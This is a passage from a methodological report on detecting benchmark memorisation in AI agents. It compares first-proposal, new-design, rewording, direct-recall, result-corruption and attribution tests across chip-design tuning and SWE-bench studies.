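| New, unpublished multiplier | −4% | 1% | 5 points |

General knowledge seems to account for about 5 points, and recall probably accounts for the other 4. A renamed-design test would not detect the 4 points due to recall if the model recognised `blk7` from its cell count.

A batch average can hide one remembered setting among 24 ordinary ones, so the researchers should also read the proposals and look for unusual published values. The Claude Sonnet 4 run that Ghose and colleagues list for IBEX had a target clock period of 5,764 picoseconds, over four times the default effective clock period. Its wiring adjustment for the upper metal layers was 0.10, below the paper's range for that parameter, which starts at 0.2. An agent that started with both values would almost certainly have seen the paper, and checking for them requires no flow runs.

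Ghose and colleagues may already have the data for a first-batch comparison. In the conference version of their paper, they state that each row of their IBEX table, from 5 to 30 rounds, comes from a separate run, and they describe the renaming test as the same experiment. In the four-parameter test, the clock period for `obfs` rises from 1,281 to 1,283 picoseconds between rounds 20 and 25, which would not happen if the table tracked the best clock period in a single search. This rise makes separate searches more likely, although the clock period falls steadily at the other checkpoints, as it would in a single search. It also makes the narrower confidence interval for that test more believable. If the searches were separate, the logs contain six first batches under each name.

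Good early designs do not prove that an agent is recalling a benchmark, as a study of medical stents shows. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent could set roughly 1,650 values and run up to 15 simulations. It had to reduce the strain in the crowns, the bends in the struts where damage tends to begin. It cut the strain measure by 32%, and three quarters of the reduction came from its first three designs, which it proposed after seeing only the results for the original stent.

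In an earlier pilot, a single call to the model produced a stent design with 7.5% less strain. When the researchers left out the table of results for each crown, the model proposed the same kind of change, about half as large. When they gave it the numbers without the physics, it made a useless change. The first idea therefore depended on knowing what the part was. The model could have recalled the idea, since the stent derives from a published design, but ordinary mechanics is enough to explain it. The original crowns bent mostly at the tip, where they were narrowest, and the model proposed struts of uniform width.

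First proposals also miss recall that comes later, for instance when the model recognises a problem only after seeing several results.

### New designs

A model can't have memorised a circuit that didn't exist when its training ended. Researchers don't have to hide anything about a new circuit, so re-identification isn't a problem, but they do have to find an equally difficult public circuit to compare it with.

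In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from SWE-bench that engineers had checked by hand. The model solved 46.8% of them, but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. The gap of nearly 30 points doesn't show memorisation, because the newer tasks may be harder.

In chip design, researchers can match the circuits' type, technology, number of cells and default clock period. They can also measure difficulty with a numerical optimiser such as OR-AutoTuner, which has no memory of any circuit. The estimate of recall is then

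M = (agent − optimiser, public circuit) − (agent − optimiser, new circuit).

Suppose the agent improves the public circuit by 14% and the new one by 9%, while the optimiser improves them by 11% and 8%. The agent leads the optimiser by 3 points on the public circuit and 1 point on the new one, so M = 3 − 1 = 2 points. M is smaller than the 5-point drop in the agent's own results because the new circuit is harder for the optimiser too. Attributing M to recall assumes that the agent's skill gives it the same lead over the optimiser on both circuits, so one pair of circuits is not enough.

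A new design can still contain old parts. A processor released last month may include a multiplier that has been public for years, and general familiarity with that multiplier would help the agent on both circuits.

New tests also go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models or exposure to the tasks could explain the rise, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between them. A chip team would need to use a new circuit for each generation of models or keep its circuits private.

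### Rewriting the task

An older approach keeps the task and changes its description. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Its developers rewrote the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and an agent using GPT-4o did about equally well with either version. This was reassuring, but the data files stayed the same, so a model could still recognise a competition from them.

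Chen and colleagues have since compared this kind of rewriting with changes to the code itself. They had a language model reword the SWE-bench task descriptions. Separately, they renamed the projects' files, classes and functions, reordered functions within files, or rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version of SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
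|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Reworded description | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Reordered code | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Rewording the description lowered scores by at most 2 points, whereas new names lowered them by 6 to 7. A test like MLE-bench's could find no effect while the model still used clues elsewhere in the task. But the new names also removed meaning. Chen and colleagues changed `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example, which would confuse even a programmer who had never seen the project.

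To check whether the changes simply made tasks harder, the researchers applied all four to the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the changes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks, and the same proportional loss here would be only about 5 tasks, which chance could easily hide.

The number of actions is more informative. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on the older tasks but only 8% more on the newer ones. It used most of the extra actions on the older tasks to find the relevant code. This is consistent with the model already knowing where to find code in the familiar projects, although it may have known the projects rather than the particular bugs.

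### Asking for the answer

In a direct-recall test, researchers ask the model for details of a test item without giving it the material needed to work them out. Unlike renaming, this can show exactly what the model remembers. It also takes little compute, because it requires no agent runs.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and a bug description and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some descriptions mention the file, so the researchers also scored the tasks whose descriptions contained no file paths or import statements. The table shows those results.

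| Source of the tasks | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 66% | 56% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63% | 65% | 50% |
| Newer bugs in the same projects | 50% | 47% | 32% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 42% | 35% |

o3's 20-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to the newer bugs is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Unless the newer bugs were harder to locate, the drop suggests that the models had memorised more about the benchmark's bugs than about the projects in general.

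Liang and colleagues also argue that the models had memorised the Verified tasks more than the rest of SWE-bench. The filtered results support this only weakly. Six of the ten models did better on the Verified tasks, two did equally well and two did worse.

A model may also name the correct file through ordinary familiarity with the project, just as a programmer who uses Django, a popular web framework, can often guess which file contains a given feature. Familiarity is a weaker explanation when a model recites the code itself. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. Of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus produced, 34.9% matched the real code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer bugs in the same projects. But the models' code was only a few percentage points closer to the fixed function than to the buggy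 one, so much of what they remembered may have been the old code, without the fix.

In another test, the models saw only the lines before each change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues report this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear how many of the blocks a model could have guessed.

In the audit reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 received each task's solution and had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce anything it had memorised about the task. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the details of the bug and the exact fix, with line numbers, none of which it could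 have worked out from the prompt.

The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the prompt included a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a programmer could guess most of the two-line fix from that. OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, but OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks each model could recite.

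The audit also found evidence of recall in tasks with flawed tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked features that the description didn't mention. An agent can pass such tests only by luck or by knowing something that the task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the description didn't specify, and the Django version that introduced it.

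Chen and colleagues estimated how common recall was by having experts reveal each task description piece by piece and check whether the model supplied details it hadn't yet received. Every model did so for more than 65% of tasks, but these details included file and function names it could have guessed. For more than 18% of tasks, the models supplied parts of the actual fix or its tests, which is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

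Even so, a model that can recite an answer may also be able to work it out. *SHERLOC* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-235B could locate bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Given only the bug descriptions, with file paths hidden, the model found 57.9% of the correct locations. With access to the project and search tools, it found 80.0% with the paths hidden and 81.3% with them visible. The model knew a lot in advance, but an agent that can search the code may find many of the same locations without that knowledge.

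Researchers could ask a fresh copy of the model for the clock tree settings that AutoTuner found for IBEX in SKY130HD. Asking for the cluster size (published as 37) and diameter (95) is a better test of recall than asking for the core utilisation (40%), which many models would guess. As with asking the model to identify a design, researchers can use unpublished circuits to measure how often it guesses right by luck, and a failure to answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't memorised the settings.

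### Corrupting the results

Researchers can alter the measurements before the agent reads them and use the true measurements to score its work. An agent that solves the problem from measurements should then do worse, while one that relies on memory should be less affected, whether or not the design has a new name.

Starostina and colleagues replayed the agent's stent run up to a chosen point, then let it continue twice with the real results and twice with results shuffled between crowns of the same kind. The shuffled numbers still looked plausible, but the highest strains appeared in the wrong places.

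After the first round, the agent made 18 predictions about which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. With shuffled results, 14 of these were among the five most strained crowns in the false data, and only one was among the five that were really most strained. Random picks from the stent's 60 crowns would be right about 1.5 times in 18. With the real results, 12 of the 18 predictions were among the five most strained crowns.

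The agent's changes to individual crowns also depended on the data. Just before the best design of the original run, the agent aimed its changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations with real results and in neither continuation with shuffled results. However, with shuffled results, it changed settings that affected the whole stent rather than moving its main reinforcement to the crowns that the false data showed as most strained.

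This is good evidence that the agent read its results, but it does little to show where most of the gain came from. The first round had already produced three quarters of it. The changes to individual crowns came in the last two rounds, and the researchers report that those rounds changed the strain by no more than rebuilding the same design would. The test also had only two continuations of each kind, and the researchers did not simulate the resulting designs.

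Ghose and colleagues corrupted the results less severely. In one test on IBEX in ASAP7, they randomly changed every measurement by up to 5% in either direction. In another, they changed only the early estimates from the clock tree stage, by up to 20%. The agent used tools to tune twelve parameters. Each column shows the result for the measurement the agent was told to minimise. F is the combined score, which is 2 for the default layout.

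| Measurements the agent received | WL (µm) | ECP (ps) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97,305 | 1,248 | 1.812 |
| All changed by up to 5% | 104,427 | 1,268 | 1.872 |
| Early estimates changed by up to 20% | 106,898 | 1,272 | 1.894 |

The noise clearly made wirelength worse. Both noisy runs had longer wirelength than all twenty runs with unchanged measurements, the worst of which reached 99,820 micrometres. The improvement over the default fell from 15.6% to 9.4% with noise in every measurement, and to 7.3% with noise in the early estimates. Both combined scores were also worse than those of all ten repeats with unchanged measurements, but the clock periods were within the normal range.

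So the agent relied on feedback for a good part of its wirelength gain. The gain that remained with noise doesn't have to come from memory, because noise of this size leaves most of the information intact. A random change of up to 5% has a standard deviation of about 2.9%, and averaging the results of 25 similar settings reduces that to about 0.6%, so an ordinary optimiser could still learn from the data. Ghose and colleagues did not test OR-AutoTuner with the same noise, which would have shown how much loss to expect without any recall.

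The 20% test is harder to interpret because the early estimates only replace results from runs that time out. Noise in them should do little harm unless many runs time out or the agent uses the estimates more often than the paper describes. The tools also complicate both tests. If the agent passes false data to its Gaussian process, the proposals will get worse even if the language model ignores the results.

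Shuffling the results within each batch would be a stronger test for chip tuning, preferably with the agent given no tools. Each setting would get another setting's result, so the agent could learn almost nothing about which settings work. Suppose it still beats a random search with the same number of flow runs by 5 points on `fastmul`, but by only 1 point on a new multiplier. General knowledge would explain about 1 point, and recall would be the most likely explanation for the other 4.

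An agent may notice that its results make no sense and fall back on what it already knows. It would then seem to depend on memory more than it does in normal use.

### Attributing answers to memory

Some researchers try to divide an agent's correct answers among memorisation, lookup and reasoning. *Memorization, Retrieval, and Reasoning in LLM-Driven EDA* (ICML 2026) does this for timing repair on FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The system, TimingLLM, diagnoses why a signal arrives at the wrong time and proposes a fix. The researchers tested it on 658 timing violations from 12 designs and attributed about 68% of the correct diagnoses on common violation types to memorisation.

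That figure depends on how the paper defines memorisation. The abstract gives it "under our attribution metric" but does not define the metric, so the number alone can't support a claim about stored test items. If the metric counted every diagnosis that stayed correct without retrieved documents or step-by-step reasoning, it would also count general knowledge as memorisation, such as an engineer's ability to recognise a common fault at a glance.

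It is also unclear which part of the system any recall would come from. *Toward Intelligent Static Timing Analysis Agents* (Elsayed, 2026) describes a version of TimingLLM with the same numbers of designs and violations as the ICML study, in which a random forest, a conventional statistical classifier, predicts the cause of each violation from ten measured features. If the ICML study also used this setup, the 68% may partly reflect the classifier rather than the language model.

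Elsayed's classifier seems to depend on familiar cases. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 on the kind of design it was trained on and about 0.8 on other kinds. But its overall score in cross-validation, which tests on held-out cases, was only 0.82, so the perfect scores may come from testing the classifier on its own training cases.

To tell convincingly whether the agent is recalling fixes or solving problems, the researchers would need to change something that affects only recall. For example, they could alter a known violation so that its published fix no longer works, then count how often the language model still proposes that fix. They would also need to test whole designs that were in neither the classifier's training data nor the document collection.

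The table compares the tests by the route to a good score that each can detect.

| Test | Route it detects | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposals | Memorised settings that the agent uses at once | One batch of flow runs per repeat | General knowledge also gives a good start |
| New designs | Memorisation of public designs, even if the model recognises them without their names | A new circuit, and full searches on both circuits | Difficulty is hard to match, and new designs soon become old |
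| Reworded descriptions | Recall that the original wording triggers | Little writing, but full runs of both versions | Code and data can still identify the task |
| Direct recall | Stored names, settings and solutions | A few model calls per item | Doesn't show whether the agent uses what it knows |
| Corrupted results | Success that doesn't depend on feedback | Full searches, or short continuations of a saved run | Can't separate recall from general knowledge without a new design |
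| Attribution | Whatever the metric defines as memorisation | Repeated runs with parts of the system removed | The metric may count ordinary knowledge as memorisation |
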